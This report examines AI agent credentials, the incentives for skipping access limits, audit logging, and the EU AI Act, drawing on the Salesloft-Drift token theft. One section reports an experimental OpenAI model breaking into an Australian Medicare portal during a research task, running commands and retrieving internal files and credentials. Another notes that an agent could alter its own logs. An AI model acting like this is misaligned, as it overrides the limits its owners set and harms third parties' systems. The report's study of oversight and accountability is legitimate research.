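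She can also create a separate role for the support agent that only allows it to read orders. The access system fits an agent with one job in one company's cloud well enough, so a poor fit doesn't explain the static key. The limited use of short-lived credentials in the Akeyless survey is some evidence that companies leave available technology unused, although some of those agents may have needed services that don't issue such credentials.

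Noyan accepts that workload identity can limit what a program may do, and that companies can already grant people temporary access on request. But neither method sets permissions according to the task. The GitHub agent would get a role broad enough for everything its programmer might ask, though only for an hour at a time.

| Where the agent works | What existing tools provide | What is still missing |
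|---|---|---|
| In the company's cloud, using that cloud's services | Short-lived credentials, with a scope for each role | A scope for each task |
| With an outside service that supports OAuth | Short-lived tokens, with the scopes the service offers | A safe place for the refresh token |
| With an outside service that accepts only static keys | A vault or broker to hide the key | Expiry, and often a narrow scope |
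| On a programmer's laptop | The programmer's own logins, which may be short-lived | A separate identity and scope for the agent |
| Through sub-agents at several companies | Token exchange, where every party supports it | A common format, and revocation that reaches every job |

Workload identity can also add to an agent's ambient authority. Any program on a cloud machine may be able to request the machine's credential, so an agent that can run commands might get access its developer did not intend. Kenney and colleagues tested this by calling the addresses where Google's and Amazon's machines obtain credentials. Neither address responded within six seconds, which suggests that Corvic's environment blocks such requests.

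If poor fit were the main cause, static keys would be rare among single-purpose agents that use only their own company's cloud, and common among agents that depend on outside services. No study has compared the two groups. A researcher could start with Skverer's list of open-source MCP servers that rely on static keys and check how many of the services behind those servers also offered short-lived tokens.

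At least some existing access systems don't fit agents, as Trail of Bits pointed out. One of Corvic's own test connections was to FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which expects an API key in the web address of each request. The vault's settings put the key in a header instead, so the call failed. Correct settings would have let the agent use FRED without seeing the key, but the key would have stayed valid for just as long.

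A stolen FRED key gives a thief little, because the data are public. If the shop's payment company accepted only static keys, the developer could ask for a read-only one, keep it in a broker and replace it every month. Monthly replacement would cut a one-permission key from 8,760 permission-hours to 730, and she would have to update the key only in the broker. She could not cut it to one permission-hour unless the payment company began issuing access tokens.

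## The case that skipping the limits pays, and who bears the losses

Replacing a payment key every month takes the shop's developer some time, and if a thief gets hold of a key she hasn't replaced, customers may lose far more than she does. She could know the risk, have a narrower credential available, and still decide that using it isn't worth the trouble. Skipping the limits would then be in her interest, and sometimes it is in everyone's.

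### When the precaution costs more than the harm

Herley, a Microsoft researcher, made this argument about ordinary internet users in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). People often call these users lazy for choosing weak passwords and ignoring warnings. Herley argued that they are rational to reject most security advice, because following it burdens them more than the attacks it prevents would.

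If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of an attack by Δp, and an attack causes the victim a loss of H, the precaution is worth taking only if its yearly burden is less than Δp × H. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average user then loses six minutes a year, so a precaution that takes more than about a second a day wastes more time than the attack does.

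Herley's figures for phishing show a wider gap between the time spent on precautions and the time lost to attacks. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and at 10 hours lost per victim, that averages 2.22 minutes per user. Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss. Users respond to that average rather than to the worst case that warnings usually describe.

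The argument fits many agent prototypes. Suppose the shop's developer is testing the support agent on a separate machine with 50 invented orders. The only real credential there is a static key for a language model, with $20 of prepaid credit. Even if a thief were certain to spend the $20, two hours of work on a better credential would cost more than it saved. She doesn't need an audit trail either, since no customer will dispute a refund.

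This works only if the agent can't get out of the sandbox. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that could delete production data. H in the developer's calculation has to cover everything the agent can reach. If the test machine also holds a key to the real shop, H is much more than $20.

Herley's users also differ from agent builders in ways that weaken the argument. They face a daily chore, while a builder sets a credential's scope once and revisits it occasionally. Much of what his users lose is their own time, since banks refund most stolen money and US rules cap a customer's liability at $50 if they report the loss within two days. Herley counts this protection as one more reason for users to ignore advice, but he also compares the cost of following advice with everyone's losses, including the banks', and argues that much of it still isn't worth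 following. Skipping the limits could make sense for a builder if she counts only her own losses, but not if she counts everyone's.

Herley writes that most of the advice is beneficial but takes too much effort to follow, and that nobody can design good advice without knowing how often an attack succeeds. The counts of open servers and leaked keys don't provide that rate for agents, because they measure opportunities for misuse rather than misuse itself. Developers and security managers who disagree about whether skipping the limits is worthwhile are therefore both guessing how likely an attack is to succeed.

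### Adding the customers' losses

Suppose the support agent goes live, and limiting its credential would cost the developer $200 (all figures here are invented). Each year there is a 1% chance that someone misuses the unlimited credential, which would cost her $10,000 and her customers another $90,000.

| Whose losses count | Loss if misuse happens | Expected loss per year | Do the limits pay in the first year? |
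|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $10,000 | $100 | No, they cost $200 |
| The developer's and her customers' | $100,000 | $1,000 | Yes, by $800 |

The developer saves $100 on average by skipping the limits, and her customers bear an expected $900 in losses that they never agreed to and probably don't know about. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The externality in this example comes from too little security, whereas Herley uses the word for the effort that excessive security advice imposes on users.

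The table assumes that the limits prevent all misuse, which they don't. If they prevented only half of it, they would save everyone combined $500 a year, which would still justify their $200 cost, but they would save the developer only $50. If the $200 is a one-off cost and the agent runs for three years, the developer's own expected loss without limits rises to $300, and skipping them no longer pays even for her. A developer who expects to abandon the project within a year therefore has a stronger case for skipping the limits than one who is building a permanent product.

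Courts or contracts could also change her decision by making her liable for a small share of her customers' losses. If she had to cover a ninth of them, her loss from misuse would double to $20,000 and her expected loss would reach $200, the cost of the limits. But a small company can't pay out more than it owns, so one with $10,000 in the bank would risk about the same amount whatever a court decided.

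### How thieves used Drift's tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. It belongs to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025 a thief used Drift's OAuth tokens to copy those records.

The intrusion began months earlier. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and used it to download code and add a guest user. The thief then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated for Salesloft, reported that the thief had used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets and had copied secrets from environment variables. One of these secrets may have given the thief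 access to the Amazon environment, but Mandiant's summary doesn't confirm this. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the thief got into the GitHub account.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | The thief explores Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 to 18 August | The thief uses Drift's tokens to query customers' Salesforce records |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke the tokens |
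| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare, one of the victims |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |
| 5 to 16 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Nobody outside the companies can tell how long the tokens had been valid. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the theft, gives neither an issue date nor a lifetime. SlashID calls the tokens long-lived and poorly scoped, but it sells protection against such attacks and did not take part in the investigation. Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so the connections could probably renew themselves until someone stopped them.

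Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, published a log of a theft from its Salesforce account (Cloudflare, 2025). The thief first logged in on 12 August and last appeared on 17 August, so the access lasted at least four and a half days, through one token or several renewals. Copying the text of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes, well within the life of a one-hour token.

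Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the often-repeated figure of 700 victims does not mean 700 confirmed thefts. The thief queried support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, then searched the results for credentials such as Amazon keys and passwords. Larsen and colleagues later found that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

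An AI agent had little to do with the theft. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* calls Drift a "third-party AI agent" in its headline, The Record calls it an AI chatbot, and Cloudflare describes it as a way for website visitors to get in touch. None of these accounts describes a language model choosing a harmful action or following a planted instruction. The thief took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment and used them with ordinary scripts. The breach is therefore evidence about what happens when one supplier holds credentials for hundreds of customers, as many agent builders do, but not about how agents behave.

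### Who paid for the Drift breach

Some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted keys and passwords into support requests, and they didn't learn that a thief had copied the text until 16 days later. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data, saw no sign of misuse, and replaced them. But it couldn't replace passwords or keys issued by other companies, so it urged customers to do that themselves.

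Cloudflare also spent time on its response. It disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, issued new secrets for all of them, removed Salesloft's software from its systems and built tools to search the stolen text. It apologised to its customers and wrote that when attackers compromise a tool it has chosen, "we own the consequences". It gave no dollar figure. If each of the 700 organisations had spent only 40 hours on its response, the total would be 28,000 hours. The 40 hours is an invented number, and surely too low for Cloudflare.

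Salesloft also lost from the breach. It had to hire investigators, and customers went without Drift for 11 days. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store and temporarily cut off Salesloft's main product, although investigators found no sign that the thief had used that product's connections. No figures have been published for these losses, so we can't tell whether customers bore nine-tenths of the breach's total loss, as in the worked example, or half. But the breach does show that a supplier's own losses can be large enough to make better limits worthwhile, even if it ignores everyone else's.

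A builder who chooses static keys leaves customers with part of the cleanup. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves, inside each service.

Two companies avoided the worst of the Salesloft-Drift breach. Sophos, a security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, which it says greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). Xcitium's *Salesloft-Drift Data Breach* reports that Okta, which sells login systems, blocked a request made with a stolen token because it came from an unfamiliar internet address.

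These cases complicate the claim that people skip limits because others bear the loss. Cloudflare stood to lose from a theft of its own support records, and it has more security expertise than almost any other customer. Yet the thief could use Drift's credential to count Cloudflare's accounts, contacts and users and to export its support cases in bulk, which seems like more access than a website chatbot needs. Cloudflare now recommends that other firms check outside applications for least privilege and restrict the addresses from which they can connect. Jer Crane of PocketOS also had his own business at stake, but he didn't know what his token could do. People who would bear the loss have a reason to set limits, but they still have to notice that the limits are missing.

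There is no sign that Salesloft weighed the cost of tighter limits against its customers' losses and chose to skip the limits. After the breach, it cut privileges to the lowest level necessary, shortened sessions on internal systems and stopped using GitHub personal access tokens. It evidently could have made these changes earlier, but cost, inattention or a belief that its existing controls were enough might explain why it didn't.

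### Who decides and who answers inside a firm

Within one company, too, some people can save money by skipping the limits while others bear the losses. Suppose misuse would cost the shop $50,000, making the expected loss $500 a year. The $200 limits then pay for the company as a whole. But if the product team's budget would bear only a tenth of the loss, the team's expected share is $50 a year, and skipping the limits still looks sensible to the team. The team also saves the $200 immediately, while the misuse may happen after its members have left.

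*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) offers some evidence on who is in charge. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. As in the Akeyless survey, security and IT staff answered for developers too.

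One question was about who mainly determines how agents log in and what they can access, and another was about who is held responsible when an agent does something unintended.

| Group | Decides on agents' access | Held responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security or IT | 47% (28% security, 19% IT) | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| Identity and access management team | 9% | – |
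| Business or product owners | – | 18% |
| Several teams together | – | 9% |
| The person who started the agent | – | 6% |
| No clear owner | 9% | – |
| Unsure | – | 15% |

The two columns don't match, although Baron doesn't report how individual respondents answered both questions. Since 47% named security or IT as the decision-maker and only 28% held them responsible, at least 19% must have named them as the decision-maker without holding them responsible. Many of those respondents may have been unsure whom the company would hold responsible. At most 21% can have named developers for both. According to the security and IT staff who responded, then, developers in most of these organisations do not both control an agent's access and answer for it alone.

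The evidence that AI agent access has no owner is weaker than some of the publicity suggests. In Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 77% of respondents named a department and only 9% said there was no clear owner, though the headline claims that at most companies "nobody knows". Aembit puts the words "Almost no one owns AI agent identity" next to a different 9%, the share who named the identity and access management team, but a company where the security department makes the decision also has an owner.

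Naming an owner for an agent may do little to settle who is held responsible when something goes wrong. Among respondents, who could choose several answers, 43% said their agents use shared service accounts and 31% said agents act under a human user's identity. If an agent issues bad refunds under an employee's name, the company may blame the employee, and the team that chose the credential has less to fear. The survey found that 32% of organizations can distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". Baron's summary turns this into 68% that can't clearly distinguish them, but that group probably includes many that can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they can trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them.

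Survey respondents also estimated how much engineering time it takes to set up and maintain authentication or credential handling for a typical agent.

| Engineering time per agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than one day | 17% |
| One to three days | 23% |
| Four to ten days | 20% |
| More than ten days | 7% |
| Unsure | 32% |

The median estimate was one to three days. At $100 an hour, three eight-hour days cost $2,400, which is 12 times the $200 in the worked example and more than everyone's combined expected loss of $1,000 in the first year. On those figures, skipping the limits would be reasonable for an agent that runs for one or two years, even counting customers' losses. But a static key also takes time to set up and maintain, so only part of the three days is spent on limits. Baron suggests that this work may push teams towards shared accounts and long-lived credentials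 as shortcuts. That is plausible, but the survey didn't ask teams why they chose the accounts or credentials they use.

### When the prototype's key goes live

Release dates could make this worse, because a team that misses one loses something immediately. Most evidence of deadline pressure comes from people who use coding agents, such as the interviewee who would skip the checks with three hours left to deliver. People who build agents probably face it too, but those interviews don't show that a deadline led anyone to issue a broader credential.

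Skipping limits can also be sensible for a prototype and become a bad decision once the agent is in real use, without anyone making a mistake on a particular day. In the sandbox, the shop's developer was right to ignore limits, since the most she could lose was $20. Suppose the demonstration goes well, and her manager asks her to connect the agent to the real order system by Friday. She uses the quickest key she can get, which has all 12 permissions, and plans to replace it after the launch. The possible loss has risen from $20 to $100,000, but she is still relying on the code and habits she developed for the prototype.

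By the following week, replacing the key is riskier because customers now rely on the agent and will notice the failures if the new key lacks a permission. The developer may well put off the change when she weighs a visible failure this week against a theft that has a 1% chance of happening this year.

It is hard to judge from existing figures how often prototype keys stay in use after launch. GitGuardian's retest of leaked secrets suggests that people leave keys in place for years, but those keys may not have started in prototypes. A company could find out by comparing when it issued each live agent's credential with when the agent first handled real data. If many of the credentials came first, prototypes are part of the cause. The company could also set every prototype key to expire before the planned launch, so that someone has to choose a new one for the live agent.

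### Lawsuits, contracts and insurance

Customers can try to recover their losses in court. In October 2025, plaintiffs filed a proposed class action over the August breach against Salesloft and AppFolio, another software company, in a federal court in Georgia (Caulder, 2025, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*). A filing doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong or will pay.

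*Salesforce Must Face Claims Over Customer Data Breach* (Rothauser, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge in California largely refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Salesforce over data from Allianz, Farmers Group and TransUnion. Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) links the suits over those companies' data to social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, so the ruling is not about Drift's tokens.

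According to the same Bloomberg Law article, a panel of federal judges declined to combine most of the Salesforce suits and observed that most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce. People tend to sue the company they gave their data to. A builder who sells agents to other businesses may therefore be less likely to be sued than the businesses that deploy them.

Suppliers can face legal claims even when they don't deal directly with the people harmed by a breach. In March 2026 a judge let negligence claims proceed against Movate over its alleged part in a breach at PowerSchool, an education technology company, which exposed data on nearly 50 million students and teachers (Bloomberg Law, *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach*, 2026). Snowflake, a cloud data company, also failed to stop a consumer class action after thieves took data from at least 165 organisations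 that used it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Snowflake's clients could have prevented the breach by using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If courts accept that kind of argument, a platform could become liable for breaches that happen because its customers left a protection off.

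Other defendants have won before anyone examined their security. Bloomberg Law's *Grede Holdings Beats Employees’ Lawsuit Over 2025 Data Breach* (2026) describes a negligence claim that failed because the employees had not adequately pleaded damages. Bloomberg Law also reports that a suit against Smart ERP Solutions, a business software provider, failed because the plaintiffs hadn't specified which state's law applied.

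None of these rulings involved an AI agent, and the ones that favoured plaintiffs only allowed the cases to continue. The shop's developer can't use them to work out whether she should expect to pay a ninth of her customers' losses, the share that would make the limits worth $200 to her. But the rulings show that a customer with a real loss may still recover nothing, and a developer who knows this will give less weight to the risk of having to pay.

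A contract could be more predictable than a lawsuit. A business that buys an agent could require the builder to pay for any misuse of its credentials, or to use tokens that expire within an hour. But the builder could equally insist on capping its liability at a year's fees. The incentive argument depends heavily on which of these terms are common, and a sample of real contracts for agent products would help settle that.

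Insurance can weaken or strengthen a developer's reason to limit credentials. If a policy covers her $10,000 loss and costs the same whatever credential she uses, she has even less reason to spend $200 on limits. An insurer could offer a discount for safer credentials, but if it covers only her own loss, the limits save it at most $100 a year, less than the $200 she would spend on them in the first year. Clari/Salesloft's trust page says that the company has cyber insurance, but not what the policy covers or whether the insurer paid anything for the Drift breach.

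If the policy also covers her customers' claims, and the customers can recover their losses, the limits save the insurer up to $1,000 a year. The insurer could then offer her a $300 discount, and both would gain. But it would first have to find out what the agent's credential permits and when it expires. That may be difficult, since a third of the respondents in Baron's survey didn't know how often their own organisation replaced its agents' credentials.

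## Why audit logging is skipped even where debugging logs are kept

An insurer or court deciding who pays for a bad refund needs to know who caused it. The shop's developer may be unable to tell them, even with a detailed log of everything the support agent did, because she designed the log to help her find faults. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that most agent systems in use today can't show with confidence what happened, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible, but they don't count such systems. The survey by Wu and colleagues doesn't provide a count either, because the 20% of coding-agent users who said they log or audit an agent's actions could have meant debugging logs or audit logs.

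### One refund, recorded twice

Suppose the support agent refunds $60 for order 4417, and the shop's rules require an employee to approve any refund over $50. The agent's first request to the payment company times out, so it tries again and succeeds. The developer could record this in two ways.

| | Debugging log | Audit entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's message and the agent's instructions, in full | A reference to the conversation |
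| Action and object | Refund tool, order 4417, $60 | Refund of $60 on order 4417 |
| Error | Timeout after 10 seconds, then a second attempt | – |
| Agent | – | Support agent, version 12 |
| Person | – | Customer 2291 asked for the refund |
| Authority | – | Employee 31 approved it at 14:01 |
| Credential | – | Token number 7F3A, valid for refunds until 15:00 |
| Result | "Success" | One refund, with the payment company's reference number |
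| Protection against alteration | None, as it is an ordinary text file | A separate service signs each entry and links it to the one before |

The debugging log is more useful for repairing the agent because it shows what the model read and where the request failed. But it can't show whether an employee approved the refund. Nian and colleagues call such a question undecidable because, if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, no number of entries can establish whether someone broke the rule.

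Real logging tools often resemble the middle column. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes software that records an agent's function calls, prompts, model responses, errors and database queries. Each entry has a time, the agent's name and numbers that link it to other steps in the same run. The listed fields don't include the person behind a request, the authority for it or the credential. The paper nevertheless presents the tool as a foundation for accountability, so a developer who installs something like it could reasonably believe she has taken care of auditing.

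An ordinary log file is also easy to change, and an agent with permission to write files on the same machine could change its own log. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels. At the first, anyone with access can edit an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log accepts only new entries. At the third, each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so changing one entry breaks the links after it. At the fourth, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that produced them. AlSayyad and colleagues describe their logs as append-only, which is the second level.

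In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes having a separate program hold the agent's keys and write a signed record each time it authorizes or refuses a call. Each call also gives the service a fingerprint of the latest log entry. If a shop's agent called a payment company, for example, and the shop later rewrote its log, the payment company would have a fingerprint that no longer matched. An administrator could still switch the program off, but this would leave a visible gap in the log. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

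### When several actors share one name

The audit entry for order 4417 records a token that only the support agent uses. Many respondents in Baron's survey said their agents instead work under a person's identity or share a service account that hides which program acted.

Borrowing a person's account causes a similar problem. Suppose the shop's accountant lets an agent use her account at the payment company. The agent passes her token to a sub-agent, and a thief copies the token from a file. The accountant, the agent, the sub-agent and the thief can now all issue refunds in her name.

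| Who issued the refund | Name in the payment company's record | What the agent's debugging log contains |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant | The accountant | No matching call |
| Her agent | The accountant | A matching call |
| The sub-agent | The accountant | A matching call, if the log covers sub-agents |
| The thief | The accountant | No matching call |

Even with both records, an investigator needs something else, such as the internet address the request came from, to tell the accountant from the thief. If the agent's log has lost the entry for a refund the agent made, that refund will also look as if the accountant or the thief made it.

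Adding more detail to the agent's log wouldn't fix the missing attribution, because the payment company can record only the identity attached to the credential. Ganesan proposes giving each agent a separate credential, linked to the person's account, which the service can revoke without locking the person out. Attribution is therefore often missing because of how the developer set up access, perhaps before she thought about logs.

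Nian and colleagues describe a way to reconstruct responsibility when the logs are gone. It hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor can later work out which agent produced which passage. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the method's agent-level attribution score was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. It also covers only text, so it wouldn't show who sent a refund request.

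### Nothing breaks without an audit trail

A developer without a debugging log suffers within days, because she can't work out why her agent failed. An agent released without an audit log still answers customers and passes every test, and the first person to need that log may be an investigator a year later whom the developer will never meet.

The tools reflect the same priority. When AgentTrace can't write an entry, the agent carries on. That is sensible for debugging, since a full disk shouldn't stop customer support, but it also lets the shop pay out a refund with no record of it. The developer could instead make the system refuse the refund until it can write the entry, but customers would then notice every logging fault and complain about the outage, whereas they probably won't notice a missing record.

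In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026), Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues observe that poor logging rarely breaks the build, the automated process that assembles and tests software. They studied 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) by coding agents and 3,276 by humans in popular open-source projects. Of the 77 projects they could compare, agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than humans did in 45 projects, and in a larger share in 29. In a typical project, agents changed logging about 16% less often.

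The researchers got these figures by searching for ordinary log commands, such as those that print a warning or an error, in the software each project was developing. They didn't look at records of what the coding agents had done, so the figures don't measure how often audit trails are missing. A project could add hundreds of log commands without recording who authorized anything, or it could send audit entries to a dedicated service that the search would miss.

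The difference also doesn't mean that agents generally neglect logging. In projects where both agents and humans changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines than humans did. Ouatiti and colleagues attribute the higher rate mostly to the smaller size of the agents' pull requests. For large pull requests, the two rates were nearly the same.

Their results on instructions are more relevant to the shop. Among 1,308 agent pull requests with a linked task description or a file of standing instructions, only 61 (4.7%) came with any instruction about logging. In 41 of those, the instruction was to add logs, and the agent did so in only 5. Most of the 41 requests were in instruction files that the agent may never have received, so this isn't a clean test of whether agents follow logging instructions. Still, a developer who has a coding agent build the refund feature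 would be unwise to assume that it will add an audit trail because a project file asks for one. Ouatiti and colleagues suggest automated checks that reject code without the required logging, which would make a missing log cause a failure on the day of release.

The other study, by Nian and colleagues, is more directly about agents but no more about audit trails. They report using a tool called Agent Audit to scan six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The tool reads code without running it and flags patterns that match its rules. It produced 617 security findings, each a possible fault that someone still has to confirm. It classed 269 of them as critical, but put only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier.

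About 64% of the findings involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these are "security measurements, not direct auditability metrics", but argue that a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible because an attacker who can run commands may also be able to edit the log. However, a project could check every input and still keep no record of who approved an action. Several of the six also came out of academic research, where nobody may need to find out who was responsible for a refund.

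A direct study would randomly sample actions by agents in real use and check how many had a log entry naming the agent, person, authority and credential. Nian and colleagues define suitable measures, such as the share of actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility, but the scan didn't use them.

### What records cost to keep and read

Delay is a weak reason to skip an audit trail. Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, linked record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Some of the same researchers appear to have built Aegis, so an independent test would be useful. Aegis recorded the immediate caller more reliably than the people and agents further up the chain, who are the ones that shared accounts obscure.

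The price of storage isn't much of an excuse for the missing fields either if a developer already stores full debugging traces. An audit entry will usually be smaller than a trace that contains the whole prompt. As an invented example, suppose the support agent makes 30,000 tool calls a day, and each call produces a 2-kilobyte audit entry and a 100-kilobyte trace. A year of audit entries would take up about 22 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A year of traces would take up about 1.1 terabytes.

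Reading the records costs more than writing them. An employee who spent 10 seconds on each of the 30,000 entries would need 83 hours to review one day. Reading only the entries for that day's 40 refunds would take her under seven minutes, but she can find them only if the record reliably identifies refunds. A company can also pay for software to read the entries. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate for its new monitoring. OpenAI monitors experimental models at a very large scale, so its figure is a poor guide to what a shop would pay, but it suggests that continuous review is a much larger expense than writing the entries.

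Full traces also contain data that a company may not want to keep. Prompts include whatever customers type, such as addresses and complaints about their health. AgentTrace can record the headers of web requests, where an agent puts its access token. Unless someone filters the token out, an attacker who reads the log can steal it. Developers have already leaked many secrets through debug output.

Some customers arrange for their AI provider to keep fewer records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep an eligible customer's prompts and responses after processing a request, apart from some images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI is testing a system that searches these customers' related requests for signs of misuse and sends OpenAI only a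 limited warning. The customer then investigates using its own records. If the customer hasn't kept any, OpenAI may not have a copy either.

Privacy is a good reason to delete prompts but not to omit the audit fields. The entry for order 4417 identifies the customer by number and the token by a reference that a thief can't use. The shop could keep such entries for a year and delete full prompts after a few weeks. However, a prompt may be the only evidence of whether a customer tricked the agent into issuing a refund. If fraud tends to surface after several months, the shop has to weigh that evidence against the harm of storing everyone's messages for that long.

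### Records that someone else holds

When the agent's first refund request timed out, its log recorded an error. But the payment company may have issued the $120 refund before its reply got lost, and the developer can't find out from her own log, however detailed it is. In the Drift breach, the thief used stolen tokens from outside, so the evidence of what they copied was in the victims' Salesforce records. Nian and colleagues point out more generally that when several companies are involved, none of them may hold the complete trace.

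Because the service holds part of the record, a developer has less reason to build an audit trail. Even if she builds her part, she still depends on the service for the rest. Splitting the record also means that two organizations can each hold part of the evidence without either looking at it, as happened in Australia in 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In June an experimental OpenAI model broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it gives models research questions during training and evaluation, and that one was about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI intended the model to use published figures, but the model found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files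 of its own. OpenAI says the model did not access individual patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing old runs |
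| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |

OpenAI may therefore have had the evidence for as long as 54 days before it noticed the breach, and it then took at least another 29 days to tell the government. More detailed logging would probably not have shortened either delay. OpenAI noticed the breach when it reviewed its records, and it began that review only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. During the second delay, it already knew about the breach but did not report it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that it should have handled its response better.

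OpenAI says the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The records showed the model's task, the commands it ran and a small test file it created and read back. They are at least a good debugging log. They would be an audit trail only if OpenAI had also protected them against alteration and an outsider could use them to establish whose authority the model acted on.

OpenAI had the records but still gave the agency an account that it later had to correct. It wrote in its 10 September email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have examined the same records more closely or learned more from the Australian investigation.

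The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI is using AI to search about 50 petabytes of data for unauthorized access, password actions and sensitive credentials, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expects the search to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million. Few companies have nearly this much data, so the case is more useful as an example of unread logs than as a guide to what reading them costs.

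The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect it. Services Australia did have logs, and after the email its staff searched them to check whether the model had done only what OpenAI described. But the model had got in without a private account or password, so the server had no credential to identify it by, and the agency needed OpenAI's records to learn who was responsible.

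A credential would not necessarily have helped. In the same review, OpenAI found that its agents had queried a health reporting system in Victoria with an exposed access key, and that a model had used a crime statistics site in New South Wales that supplies credentials to visitors' browsers. Log entries containing those credentials would point to the key's owner or to the site's visitors in general, not to OpenAI.

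### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

A law can give developers a reason to keep an audit trail even when nothing breaks without one. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use.

Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. In the Salesloft breach, about six months passed between the first intrusion and Drift's shutdown, so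 a company that kept its logs for only six months could have begun deleting the earliest evidence by then.

The Act doesn't clearly require the kind of audit trail described in the refund example. Article 12 sets a minimum list of fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specifically require logs to record the credential used or who authorized the action, or require entries to be signed. Some providers may be able to comply with something close to a debugging log.

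None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Even then, many agents will remain outside the rules, because the rules classify a system mainly by its purpose and much less by what its credentials allow it to do.

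| Agent | Do the logging duties cover it? |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Assesses whether people qualify for credit | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Controls a safety function in a medical device that needs outside certification | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Answers a shop's customers and issues refunds | Generally no |
| Writes code and has access to a company's live database | Generally no |

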